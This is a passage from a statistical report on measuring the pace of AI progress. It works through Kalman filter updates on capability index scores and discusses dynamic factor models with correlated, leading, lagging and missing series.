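which is a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A miss of 0.8 points is therefore quite ordinary. As Hamaker and Berkhout explain, an innovation mixes measurement error with error in the predicted state, and here measurement noise makes up 42% of the variance.

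**Compute the gains.**

K_L = V_L⁻ / S = 3.15 / 5.40 = 0.58

K_r = C⁻ / S = 3.54 / 5.40 = 0.65

The gain for the level is a share between 0 and 1. The gain for the rate is measured in points a year per point of innovation and can exceed 1.

**Update.**

L = L⁻ + K_L × innovation = 154.23 − 0.58 × 0.80 = 153.8

r = r⁻ + K_r × innovation = 15 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 14.5

**Shrink the uncertainty.**

V_L = (1 − K_L) × V_L⁻ = 1.31

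C = (1 − K_L) × C⁻ = 1.47

V_r = V_r⁻ − K_r × C⁻ = 13.74

The level's standard deviation is now 1.1 points, down from 1.5 at the start. The rate's standard deviation is 3.7 points a year. This is below the 4.0 predicted just before the score arrived but above the 3 in August, because the score removed less uncertainty than three months of possible drift had added.

The size of the innovation does not affect any of the variances. An analyst who knows the date of the next release and the noise settings can therefore calculate in advance how precise the estimate will be after that release. The drawback is that even a very surprising score does not widen the interval, unless the analyst drops the model's assumption of normally distributed errors.

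### Four more records

The same steps apply to each later record, with the updated values as the starting point. The table gives 90% intervals, which extend 1.645 standard deviations to either side.

| Record | Predicted score | Actual score | Rate gain | Level (90% interval) | Rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 18, 2025 | 154.23 | 153.43 | 0.65 | 153.8 (151.9–155.6) | 14.5 (8.4–20.6) |
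| GPT-5.2 Pro, Dec 11, 2025 | 154.68 | 154.72 | 0.63 | 154.7 (153.1–156.3) | 14.5 (8.4–20.6) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 5, 2026 | 156.92 | 155.85 | 0.97 | 156.5 (154.8–158.1) | 13.5 (7.3–19.6) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Mar 5, 2026 | 157.49 | 157.91 | 0.91 | 157.7 (156.1–159.2) | 13.9 (8.0–19.7) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Apr 23, 2026 | 159.51 | 161.29 | 1.02 | 160.3 (158.7–161.9) | 15.7 (9.9–21.4) |

The estimated rate fell slightly over the winter and recovered in April. Both changes are small relative to the uncertainty, since every interval in the last column contains both 10 and 19 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro beat its prediction by 1.8 points, which is less than the 2.0-point standard deviation for prediction errors under the model.

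The gains also show that the filter discounts changes in the score more heavily when releases come close together. GPT-5.2 Pro arrived 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. With that gap, one extra point would raise the rate computed from the two latest scores by 16 points a year, but it would raise the filter's estimate by 0.63 points a year, or 4% as much. GPT-5.3 Codex came after another 56 days, so an extra point would raise the two-score rate by 6.5 points a year and the filter's estimate by 15% as much.

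The example leaves out GPT-5 Pro, which set a narrow record of 150.48 in October 2025. Including it barely changes the rate after Gemini 3 Pro (14.4 instead of 14.5), but raises the April rate from 15.7 to 16.4 because the low October score makes the growth that followed look steeper. The 0.7 increase is small compared with the interval, but it is as large as many of the monthly changes an observer might try to explain.

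### How much the settings matter

The starting rate is the easiest setting to check. If an analyst knows much less about it and gives it a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, the estimated rate is 13.1 after Gemini 3 Pro and 12.4 after GPT-5.3 Codex, about a point below the original estimates. By April it is 15.6, almost the same as before, and its standard deviation is 3.6 instead of 3.5. *State Space Models* says that any reasonable starting values will do for most real data. With five records, this holds for the last estimate but not for the early ones, which an analyst should either discard or report with the starting assumption.

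Measurement noise of 1.5 points is plausible for the ECI. In a later vintage from September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.8 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The thirteen records among reasoning models in that vintage also scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

The vintage used in the example has much wider intervals. Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 150.9 to 160.4, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 3 points if it is a 90% interval. But GPT-5's interval in the same table is similarly wide, even though its score is fixed at 150, so much of this uncertainty must concern the scale as a whole. An error that shifts all scores equally doesn't affect the rate, so treating the full width as independent noise would make the filter respond too slowly to new scores. The filter's intervals also leave out any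 error that stretches the scale, which does affect the rate.

R can differ between scores. If Gemini 3 Pro's score had a noise standard deviation of 3 points, its rate gain would fall from 0.65 to 0.29, and the rate would drop to 14.8 instead of 14.5. Good error estimates are therefore valuable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new version of the index intended to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models.

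The choice of q matters more, because it largely determines how quickly the estimate responds to a real change. If q is zero, the rate is an unknown constant, and every new score makes the estimate of it more certain. In QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Another Look at the Kalman Filter*, a firm observes a worker's output and tries to infer the worker's skill, which changes, and effort, which is constant like the rate here. The variance of the firm's error about effort falls from 4 to 0.004 over about a hundred periods.

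With q at 25, if records keep arriving every 52 days, the average gap in the example, the standard deviation of the rate falls to about 3.2 points a year and stays there, because each new score removes only as much uncertainty as drift has added since the last one. Setting q to zero in the example gives a rate of 15.1 points a year with a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard deviation is smaller because the model assumes that the rate cannot change, but a nowcast is supposed to find out whether it has.

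### Filter and rolling regression

Many analysts would instead fit a straight line to the latest few scores and move the window forward with each release. The table compares, in points per year, the slopes from this rolling regression on the last four records, from the filter, and from the two latest scores alone. The last column gives the smoother's estimates, which use all the data up to April.

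| After | Two latest scores | Last four records | Filter | Smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.2 | – | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 20.5 | – | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 7.4 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 26.9 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 25.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

From February to April, the rolling slope rose by half, from 12.1 to 18.2, while the filter's estimate rose by about a sixth. With measurement noise of 1.5 points, the rolling slope's standard error in April is 5.7, so its rise could easily be noise. If the pace had picked up that spring, though, the rolling regression would have shown more of the increase than the filter.

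About a fifth of the apparent speed-up between March and April came from dropping an old score. When GPT-5.5 Pro entered the window, Gemini 3 Pro's score from the previous November left it. Adding the new record alone would have raised the slope from 13.6 to 17.3, and the removal raised it further to 18.2. The filter avoids this because the influence of an old score fades gradually.

The two methods are closely related. With q at zero and a very vague prior on the starting rate, the filter gives the same answer as an ordinary straight-line fit to all six scores, 15.1 points a year with a standard error of 2.7. A larger q makes the filter discount old data faster, much as a shorter window does in the regression. Both methods therefore require a choice, but q is easier to debate because it describes how much the pace of AI progress could plausibly change in a year. The time covered by a window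 of four records varies, from 182 days in February to only 107 in March.

The filter also updates its uncertainty between releases. If no new record appeared for six months after GPT-5.5 Pro, the filter's estimate of the rate would stay at 15.7, but the 90% interval would widen from ±5.7 to ±8.2. The slope and standard error from a regression on the last four records would not change during those six months.

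Epoch AI fits a least-squares line to record-setting models, which gives a slope of 14 points a year since September 2024. To find the uncertainty in the slope, Epoch AI repeats the fit on 500 resampled versions of the index and takes the range that covers the middle 90% of the slopes. This interval reflects errors that neighbouring scores share, which is an advantage over the simple filter, which treats every error as independent. An analyst could get the same benefit by running the filter on each of the 500 versions.

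However, a straight line fitted over a long period can miss recent changes. Epoch AI's line, fitted to records up to June 2026, reaches 168.0 on November 12, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the top of that interval. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revises the index. Still, a constant-rate model has to treat the whole gap between the score and the line as scatter, while a filter with a positive q would also raise its estimate of the rate.

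### Filter and smoother

The smoother starts from the last filtered estimate and works backwards. Let x be the pair (L, r), P its covariance matrix, and F the matrix [1, Δ; 0, 1] that carries the pair across the gap. For the record at date k,

x_k(smoothed) = x_k(filtered) + J × (x_{k+1}(smoothed) − x_{k+1}(predicted))

J = P_k × Fᵀ × (P⁻_{k+1})⁻¹

The bracket in the first line is the best estimate of the next state minus the filter's prediction of it. J determines how much of that correction to apply to the estimate for date k.

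In the example, smoothing removes the apparent winter slowdown. The filter's estimate of the rate fell to 13.5 in February, but the smoother, which also uses the March and April scores, puts the February rate at 15.4 and lowers its standard deviation from 3.7 to 2.8. The smoothed rate rises gradually from 14.9 in August to 15.7 in April. The low score of GPT-5.3 Codex now looks like noise, because the two later records were higher than the filter had predicted.

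*State Space Models* compares filtering and smoothing on simulated data from a model with only a level, and finds smoothing only marginally more accurate. The difference is larger for a rate. A score gives an analyst some information about the level on the day it arrives, but later scores also give information about the rate on that day, because they reflect how far the level rose afterwards.

The smoother is better for historical questions, such as when a speed-up began. But a chart of the smoothed series would suggest that an observer in February 2026 could have known the rate was above 15, although the data available then gave an estimate of 13.5.

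### Adding a state for acceleration

The model so far has no state for acceleration, because it treats every change in the rate as a fresh shock. A third state, a, lets the rate keep rising:

L(t + Δ) = L(t) + Δ × r(t) + ½Δ² × a(t) + shock

r(t + Δ) = r(t) + Δ × a(t) + shock

a(t + Δ) = a(t) + shock

This is closer to the worry that AI is speeding up its own development, with each gain making the next one come sooner. A model with two states would then keep underpredicting growth, because it extrapolates from the latest rate.

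The extra state makes the estimated rate much less precise. The simplest counterpart to a model with this state is a curve with constant acceleration, fitted to the six scores by least squares. The curve gives an April rate of 22.4 points a year with a standard error of 8.7, compared with 15.1 and 2.7 for the straight line. Its estimated acceleration is 20 points a year per year, with a standard error of 23. An acceleration of 20 would nearly double the rate within a year, but the data are also compatible with a slight slowdown. More scores would make both estimates of the rate more precise, but even with many evenly spaced scores, the standard error of the curve's final slope is four times that of the line's slope.

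*State Space Models* warns that these models need enough data to estimate their many parameters, and recommends a Bayesian approach that uses prior knowledge. A prior would keep the estimate of the third state, acceleration, from becoming extreme, but here it would determine nearly all of the result. If the prior had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of 20 would shrink to 0.9.

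A third state, for acceleration, becomes worth adding when the simpler model's innovations are persistently positive. If the true rate rises by 5 points a year every year and records arrive every 52 days, the two-state filter eventually underpredicts scores by 0.76 points on average. Individual innovations have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so their average would take about 28 records, or four years, to reach two standard errors above zero. A company with precise monthly measurements of its own models might detect the pattern much sooner. For a public series like the ECI, two states are the better choice for now, and readers can check for acceleration by comparing the estimated rates at two dates.

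## Combining several series in a dynamic factor model

The filter in the previous section used one score per release. A dynamic factor model uses several series, so an error in any one index has less effect on the estimated rate. But AI indicators tend to be wrong at the same time and in the same direction, so adding series helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

### The equations

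For series i at time t,

x_i(t) = c_i + λ_i × f(t) + e_i(t)

e_i(t + Δ) = φ_i^Δ × e_i(t) + new noise

Here f is the common factor (frontier capability), c_i is a constant, and the loading λ_i is how much series i rises when the factor rises by one unit. The factor's level and rate follow the same two transition equations as L and r in the single-series model.

The noise e_i affects only one series and fades slowly. If a company finds a training method that helps mainly with coding tests, several of its releases in a row will do better on those tests than their general capability implies. The coefficient φ_i is the share of such a deviation that remains after a year. If it is 0.25, half remains after six months and 82% after 52 days, the average gap between records in the earlier example. In a model with independent errors, the next high score would count as new evidence of faster progress.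 The software package *sparseDFM* (Mosley, Chan and Gibberd, 2023) supports both independent and persistent errors.

METR's time horizon can serve as the second series. After GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, the filter put the level at 156.5 ECI points and the rate at 13.5 points a year. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was 12 hours, or two doublings above GPT-5's 3 hours. If five ECI points double the horizon, the loading is 0.2 doublings per point. The model then predicts 0.2 × (156.5 − 150) = 1.3 doublings, so the innovation is 0.7. The gains are

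K_L = λV_L / (λ²V_L + R)

K_r = λC / (λ²V_L + R)

The earlier example gives V_L = 0.97 and C = 2.17. The horizon's standard deviation of 0.95 doublings gives R = 0.90. If we ignore persistence in the noise, the rate gain is 0.46 points a year per doubling, and the estimated rate rises from 13.5 to 13.8 points a year. If METR could measure the horizon to within 0.3 doublings, the same reading would raise the estimate to 15.9.

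A reading's weight depends on λ²/R, which is 0.44 for an ECI score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and 0.044 for this horizon, so the horizon gets about a tenth as much weight.

### Fixing the scale

These equations, like the ECI's, have no unique solution, because the loadings and constants can offset any stretch, shift or reversal of the factor.

The simplest remedy is to give the ECI a loading of 1 and a constant of 0, which puts the factor in ECI points and the rate in points per year. *Variational Inference of Dynamic Factor Models with Arbitrary Missing Data* (Spånberg, 2022) instead sets the variance of the factor's shocks to 1. *An Extended Score-Driven Dynamic Factor Model* (Artemova, van Dijk and Vladimirov, 2025) fixes the average of the squared loadings, each divided by its series' noise variance. The ratio of two rates is the same under all three choices, but few readers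 could interpret a rate measured in shock standard deviations per year.

The series with the fixed loading has to respond clearly to the factor. If its true loading is close to zero, setting it to 1 makes all the other loadings very large and unstable.

### Series that all trend upwards

Standard dynamic factor models are built for stationary series, which fluctuate around a fixed mean. Measures of AI capability mostly rise, and any two rising series look related, even if they measure unrelated things. For example, two straight lines with positive slopes have a correlation of 1.

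Series that wander without any common cause can also appear to share common factors. Onatski and Wang (2021) show in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few principal components, which are weighted sums of the series chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, absorb nearly all the variation in such series. The usual diagnostics then indicate a few common factors where there are none. For a large number of unrelated random walks of equal size, the first component's share of the variation tends to 6/π², or 61%, and the first three together account for 83%.

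One solution is to keep the levels and give all the series a common trend, as the equations above do. This works if the series are cointegrated, meaning that each may drift from its usual relation with the trend but always returns to it. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) gives the same condition for applying principal components to trending data. In the equations, the condition is that every φ_i is below 1. A benchmark that developers train for more heavily every year might not meet it, because its scores would move steadily further from general capability.

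The other solution is to model growth:

(x_i(t + Δ) − x_i(t)) / Δ = λ_i × average rate + noise

The factor is now the latent rate itself, and a permanent shift in one series affects only one observation. But growth rates are very noisy. With an error of 1.5 points per score and 52 days between scores, the noise in each growth rate has a standard deviation of about 15 points a year. A score that is too high also raises one growth rate and lowers the next, so the model has to allow for opposite errors in neighbouring growth rates.

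*Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) describes two compromises from earlier work. Both estimate the loadings from changes in the series. One then sums the estimated changes in the factor, and the other applies the loadings to detrended levels. The paper's own method extracts factors from the errors of two-year-ahead forecasts. It works well with 50 years of data, but it removes the predictable part of growth, which an AI nowcast is supposed to measure.

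A common trend in levels is the better default for AI because the series are short and their observations are unevenly spaced. The growth version is still worth running, since Onatski and Wang advise researchers always to compare the two. If the loadings differ greatly between the two versions, the common trend may be spurious.

### Three ways to estimate the model

Doz, Giannone and Reichlin (2011) analyse the quickest method in *A two-step estimator for large approximate dynamic factor models*. The analyst computes principal components, uses them to estimate the loadings and the factor's dynamics by ordinary regression, and then runs the Kalman smoother with those estimates. The estimated factor approaches the true one as the number of series grows.

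Principal components need a table without gaps, so the two-step method suits a laboratory with dozens of complete monthly series but not the public data on AI. The *sparseDFM* package fills gaps inside a series with smooth curves and gaps at either end with the series' median, which it then smooths. This is reasonable for stationary data, but in a rising series a median at the end would look like a sharp drop in capability.

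Expectation-maximisation (EM) avoids filling in the table. The analyst starts with rough parameter values and repeats two steps. The first runs the Kalman smoother to estimate the factor and its uncertainty at each date. The second re-estimates the parameters as if the smoothed factor were data, with an allowance for its uncertainty. The steps repeat until the fit stops improving. For a series with its mean removed and independent noise, the new loading is

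λ_i = Σ(f̂ × x_i) / Σ(f̂² + v)

where f̂ is the smoothed factor, v is its variance, and the sums cover only the dates on which the series has a reading. Suppose the factor estimates are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each with a variance of 0.2, and the readings are −1, −1, 1 and 2. The loading is 5.5 / 5.8 = 0.95. An ordinary regression, which ignores the uncertainty in the factor, would give 1.10.

Bańbura and Modugno (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets*, adapted EM to any pattern of missing data and to persistent noise. They suggest it for young economies that began compiling many of their indicators only recently, and the situation with AI is similar.

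EM gives one best value for each parameter, and the filter then treats these values as known, which is risky when a series is short. Suppose a new indicator has four readings, which by chance differ from the fitted factor by only 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 points. Its estimated noise variance is 0.30 / 4 = 0.075, a standard deviation of 0.27 points, so the model would give this series about thirty times the weight of the ECI.

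A Bayesian model avoids this by adding prior information. With a prior worth ν observations of variance τ², the estimate becomes approximately

(ντ² + sum of squared residuals) / (ν + number of readings)

A prior equivalent to six readings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points gives a variance of (6 × 2.25 + 0.30) / 10 = 1.38, or a standard deviation of 1.17. The new series still gets more weight than the ECI, but less than twice as much.

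Priors on the loadings work in a similar way. Spånberg centres them on zero, which gradually removes weak series from a large model. For AI, an existing estimate, such as 0.2 horizon doublings per ECI point, is a more sensible centre. In the EM example, a prior that adds 2 to the denominator changes the loading from 0.95 to 0.71 if it is centred on zero, and to 0.96 if it is centred on 1.

Bayesian estimation also carries uncertainty about the parameters into the nowcast. Spånberg developed a fast approximation because full simulation can be too slow for institutions that update large models every day. An AI dataset is small enough for full simulation.

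### Why AI data need few parameters

Five series require five constants, five loadings, five noise variances and five persistence coefficients. The rate-shock variance brings the total to 21, and fixing the scale reduces it to 19. With eight readings per series, that leaves about two observations per parameter. Using one persistence coefficient for all five series removes four parameters, and taking the noise variances from published error intervals removes five more. The remaining ten include four loadings, which need tight priors.

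*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 project from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, shows how sparse data can make estimates unstable. The researchers fitted four skills instead of one to a table with only 6% of its cells filled, about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the same statistical model produced two different sets of skills. The runs produced consistent skills only after the researchers added two priors, one that ranked groups of human test-takers and one under which each new AI model in a family was expected to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecasts by years.

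The prior on model families would need care in a nowcast because it favours larger gains after longer gaps between releases. Where scores are scarce, the estimated rate of progress would come partly from this prior rather than from the data. Priors on noise and loadings are safer because they don't favour any particular rate.

### Errors that the series share

The simplest dynamic factor model assumes that the errors of different series are unrelated. If n indicators each have an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

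(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging five equally noisy indicators with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.20 of a single indicator's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68, so the five are equivalent to only 1 / 0.68 = 1.5 independent indicators. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 1.66 and the limit is 1.67.

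A model that assumes independence passes too much of the shared error into the level, and then into the rate, and reports too narrow an interval. Suppose the variance of the predicted level is 1 and the average of the five indicators is one point above the prediction. The model raises its estimate of the level by 0.83 points (a gain of 1 / 1.20), although the correct increase is 0.60 points (a gain of 1 / 1.68).

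The model's fit does not reveal correlated errors. If five series contained only errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their first principal component would still explain 68% of the variance, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a strong common factor.

In *A Quasi Maximum Likelihood Approach for Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Doz, Giannone and Reichlin show that correlated errors have a negligible effect on the estimated factor when there are many series and many dates. The data on AI progress have few of either. Mosley and colleagues explain that the correlation must also be weak. An error that affects every series never averages out, because it behaves like another common factor.

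AI series share errors for several reasons. The same few models appear in most of them, so if one company releases an unusually strong model, several indicators rise together. Some series are also calculated from others. The ECI uses individual benchmarks as inputs, so an analyst who includes both counts the same scores twice. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, which is partly due to this overlap. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models learn from overlapping text and that laboratories optimise for known benchmarks.

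The model can include the error that comes from sharing a release:

x_i = c_i + λ_i × (f + d_m) + e_i

Here d_m is how far model m lies above or below the frontier's smooth path, and it affects all of that model's scores. If d_m has a variance of 0.6, each series' own noise has a variance of 0.4, and the loadings are 1, the total errors in any two of the model's scores have a correlation of 0.6. The average of five scores still has an error variance of 0.6 + 0.4 / 5 = 0.68, but the filter now accounts for it. The filter can separate d_m from real progress because progress carries over to the next model and d_m does not.

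If series from the same company or type of test share errors, the analyst can add a factor for that group. Fiorentini, Galesi and Sentana do this for European inflation in *Fast ML Estimation of Dynamic Bifactor Models*, with one factor for all countries and others for regions. But group factors need many series. With only five, it is better to average closely related series before they enter the model, or to assume a correlation and test how much it affects the results. If five indicators each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.20 when the correlation between them is 0, 0.44 when it is 0.3, and 0.68 when it is 0.6.

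No statistical adjustment can remove a bias that grows in every series at once. If training aimed at benchmarks lifts all scores by an extra 2 points over six months, the estimated rate will eventually be 4 points a year too high for that period. To detect the bias, an analyst needs at least one series that it doesn't affect, such as a private test or records of real work.

### Leading and lagging series

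Some indicators move before or after capability. A lagging series depends on an earlier value of the factor:

x_i(t) = c_i + λ_i × f(t − k) + e_i(t)

To include a series that leads or lags the others, the analyst keeps past values of the factor in the hidden state. If the series leads the capability scores, the factor represents the earlier movement, and the scores depend on the factor's past values.

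Compute spending may be a leading indicator, because companies buy chips before they train models on them. Revenue and adoption may be lagging indicators, because customers need time to try a new model and reorganise their work. Todd tracks revenue, compute prices and benchmarks side by side but does not estimate any delay between them.

That delay would be very hard to estimate. If capability rises at a steady 14 points a year, a six-month delay lowers the whole series by 7 points times the loading, and a lower constant has the same effect. An analyst can tell the two apart only when the pace changes, and the public record contains perhaps one such change. So the analyst has to choose a plausible delay, or give it a prior, and check how the nowcast changes when the delay is shorter or longer.

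Lagging series also add less to a nowcast than to a history of AI progress. Suppose we knew from revenue data exactly how fast AI was progressing six months ago. With a rate-shock variance of 25, the rate would typically have changed since then by √(25 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5 points a year. A nowcast based on the old rate would therefore be about as uncertain as the estimate from the ECI alone, and real revenue data are much less precise.

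Total revenue can grow faster even when no company's growth rate has increased. Todd's figures for leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The model should therefore include each company's revenue as a separate series, on a logarithmic scale.

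Leads can also stop working when circumstances change. Suppose that, in past data, 10 percentage points of extra growth in compute spending came before a rise of 1 point a year in the rate of progress. If spending growth then jumps by 40 points because companies need chips to serve customers, a model relying on that lead would forecast a rise of 4 points a year in the rate, even though the new chips might add nothing to training.

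Economic indices have failed in this way. Artemova and colleagues report that the Philadelphia Fed discontinued its leading indices for US states after the pandemic distorted unemployment claims. The leading and coincident indices published by the Conference Board, a business research group, had historically moved together. But the leading index peaked in December 2021 and then fell for more than three years, while the coincident index kept rising. When Artemova and colleagues rebuilt both indices with their own model, the leading index turned upwards again in the second half of 2023. The way the index was built therefore explains part of the failure, but anyone using the published version at the time would have been misled.

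Leading series are most useful while better data are missing. In *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025) found that surprises in business and consumer surveys affect their GDP nowcast most at the start of a quarter and not at all by the end, once firmer data have arrived. Compute spending could similarly inform a nowcast of AI progress between major releases. It could be given a small loading, and the nowcast could also be published without it.

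### One factor or two

All of this assumes that AI capability is one quantity. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. But it warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test.

Burnham looked for further dimensions in benchmark scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He took models with at least eight scores on recent benchmarks, converted the scores to logits, filled in missing scores using similar models, and computed principal components. The first component explained about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of tests, so it looks like general capability.

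The second component contrasts agentic tasks with vision and advanced mathematics. The Agent Company, a test of office work, has a weight of 0.42, and OSWorld, a test of computer use, has 0.35. VideoMME, which tests video understanding, has −0.35, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has −0.26. Claude models had the highest scores on this component and GPT-5 the lowest. Tests of coding itself don't have some of the largest weights, although people often describe the contrast as coding against mathematics. The component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with random data.

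Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, so the differences between models on those benchmarks were mostly noise. The decline is a reason to keep checking the general factor, but it doesn't establish that AI skills have become less correlated.

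Other studies disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one. The number depends on which tests and models researchers include. These analyses also compare models with each other, while a nowcast requires evidence on whether skills improve at the same pace over time. Claude could always be better at agentic tasks than at mathematics even if both improve at the same pace.

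If skills improve at different rates, a single factor can show a false acceleration. Suppose agentic skills improve by 20 points a year and other skills by 10. An index that weights them equally rises by 15 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on agentic skills to 80%, the index rises by 18 points a year, even though neither group of skills is improving faster than before.

One factor is the sensible default for a handful of public series. A second is worth adding when each group of skills has at least three series, the one-factor model repeatedly predicts scores that are too low for one group and too high for the other, and the two-factor model predicts new scores better. Todd's argument for watching agentic skills most closely is another reason to separate them from other skills.

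The two-factor model is

x_i = c_i + λ_i × f + γ_i × g + e_i

where g is the second factor and γ_i is the series' loading on it. Mixing the two factors in different proportions can give the same predictions, so the model needs more restrictions than before. The ECI can have a loading of 1 on f and 0 on g, one agentic series a loading of 1 on g, and the two factors unrelated shocks. Then f is the progress that the ECI measures, and g is how far agentic skills have moved ahead of it. If that lead keeps growing, g needs a rate of its own, which few public datasets are large enough to estimate.

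## Missing, irregular and capped observations

Most of the data table behind a nowcast of AI progress is empty. On a typical day no company releases a major model, METR's latest results may be months old, and the newest revenue figures cover the previous quarter. The Kalman filter handles such gaps well as long as the reason a value is missing is unrelated to the value itself, but in AI data the two are often related.

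### What the filter does in a gap

When no score arrives, the filter makes its prediction and skips the update. After GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the earlier example had a level of 160.3 points and a rate of 15.7 points a year, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 3.5. The covariance of their errors was 2.30. After six months without a new score,

L = 160.3 + 0.5 × 15.7 ≈ 168

V_L = 0.96 + 2 × 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5² × 12.1 + 25 × 0.5³ / 3 = 7.3

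V_r = 12.1 + 25 × 0.5 = 24.6

The standard deviation of the rate rises from 3.5 to 5.0 points a year, and the standard deviation of the level rises from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The level loses precision faster because any error in the rate keeps adding to the error in the level.

A single new score after a six-month gap would cut the standard deviation of the rate from 5.0 to 3.3, close to the 3.2 that regular scores would have given. The frontier moves far enough in six months that a measurement error of 1.5 points matters less. The main effect of a gap is therefore a less precise nowcast until the next score arrives.

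With several series, the filter updates on whichever values exist for a given date. Spånberg writes this with an indicator a_i(t), which is 1 if series i has a value at time t and 0 if it does not. The series then adds

−½ × Σ a_i(t) × [ln(2πR_i) + (x_i(t) − c_i − λ_i f(t))² / R_i]

to the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that an analyst maximises to estimate the parameters. R_i is the variance of the series' noise. Missing values drop out of the sum, so nobody has to fill them in. A series without any values keeps its prior parameters and has no effect on the factor, which means an analyst can add a new test to the model before its first result comes out.

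### The uneven end of the data

At the end of a dataset, some series are current and others are late. Economists call this a ragged edge or, as in *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020), a jagged edge. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (García-Albán and Jarrín, 2025) builds a weekly index for Ecuador from series with very different delays. Counts of new firms come out 7 days after the week they describe, vehicle sales 15 days after the month, and GDP 105 days after the quarter. Ecuador's trade figures are weekly, but the authorities publish them only once a month, with an average delay of 45 days.

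METR publishes time horizons with a delay that varies by model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart 15 days after release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 77.

Every observation needs two dates, the date it describes and the date it became public. When a late result arrives, the analyst inserts it at the date it describes and reruns the filter from there. If the analyst instead entered Gemini 3 Pro's horizon on the day METR published it, Gemini 3 Pro would look 3.1 points too weak. The frontier would have moved that far by then, at 14.5 points a year. A constant delay would do little harm, because the series' constant would absorb the error. But delays vary, and a 15-day delay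 produces an error of only 0.6 points, so the differences would show up as false changes in the rate.

Fast series can fill in for slow ones. Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2020), in *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*, treat Dutch unemployment as a hidden quantity with a level and a slope, much as this report treats AI capability. The official survey comes out a month late, while data on Google searches about jobs are available at once. In simulations, adding such a fast source could greatly improve the nowcast. With the real Dutch data, the size of the improvement depended on choices such as the number of factors and whether the search data were weekly or monthly. Series such as daily use of a company's models might play this role for AI, but they are less closely linked to capability than job searches are to unemployment.

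### Monthly and quarterly series in one model

A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the capability of the best model on 31 March. A flow accumulates over a period, such as revenue from January to March. García-Albán and Jarrín average stocks and add up flows within each week.

They also replace calendar weeks with "pseudo-weeks", which start on the 1st, 8th, 15th and 22nd of each month. Every month then has four weeks and every quarter has twelve, so the equations keep the same size. The last pseudo-week of a month lasts seven to ten days, so a company with constant daily revenue would appear to earn up to 43% more in that week than in the one before. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier mostly removes this problem.

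For quarterly flows, van Rooijen and colleagues use a method that Roberto Mariano and Yasutomo Murasawa published in 2003. It gives each quarterly series a hidden monthly counterpart. Let x_t be the logarithm of revenue in month t, and g_t = x_t − x_{t−1} its monthly growth. The method approximates the logarithm of a quarter's average monthly revenue by the average of the three monthly logarithms. Quarterly growth is then

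⅓ × [(x_t − x_{t−3}) + (x_{t−1} − x_{t−4}) + (x_{t−2} − x_{t−5})]

Each bracket is the sum of three monthly growth rates. Collecting the terms gives

⅓ g_t + ⅔ g_{t−1} + g_{t−2} + ⅔ g_{t−3} + ⅓ g_{t−4}

The middle month has the largest weight because it appears in all three brackets. The formula uses values from up to four months earlier, so van Rooijen and colleagues need at least four lags of their factors.

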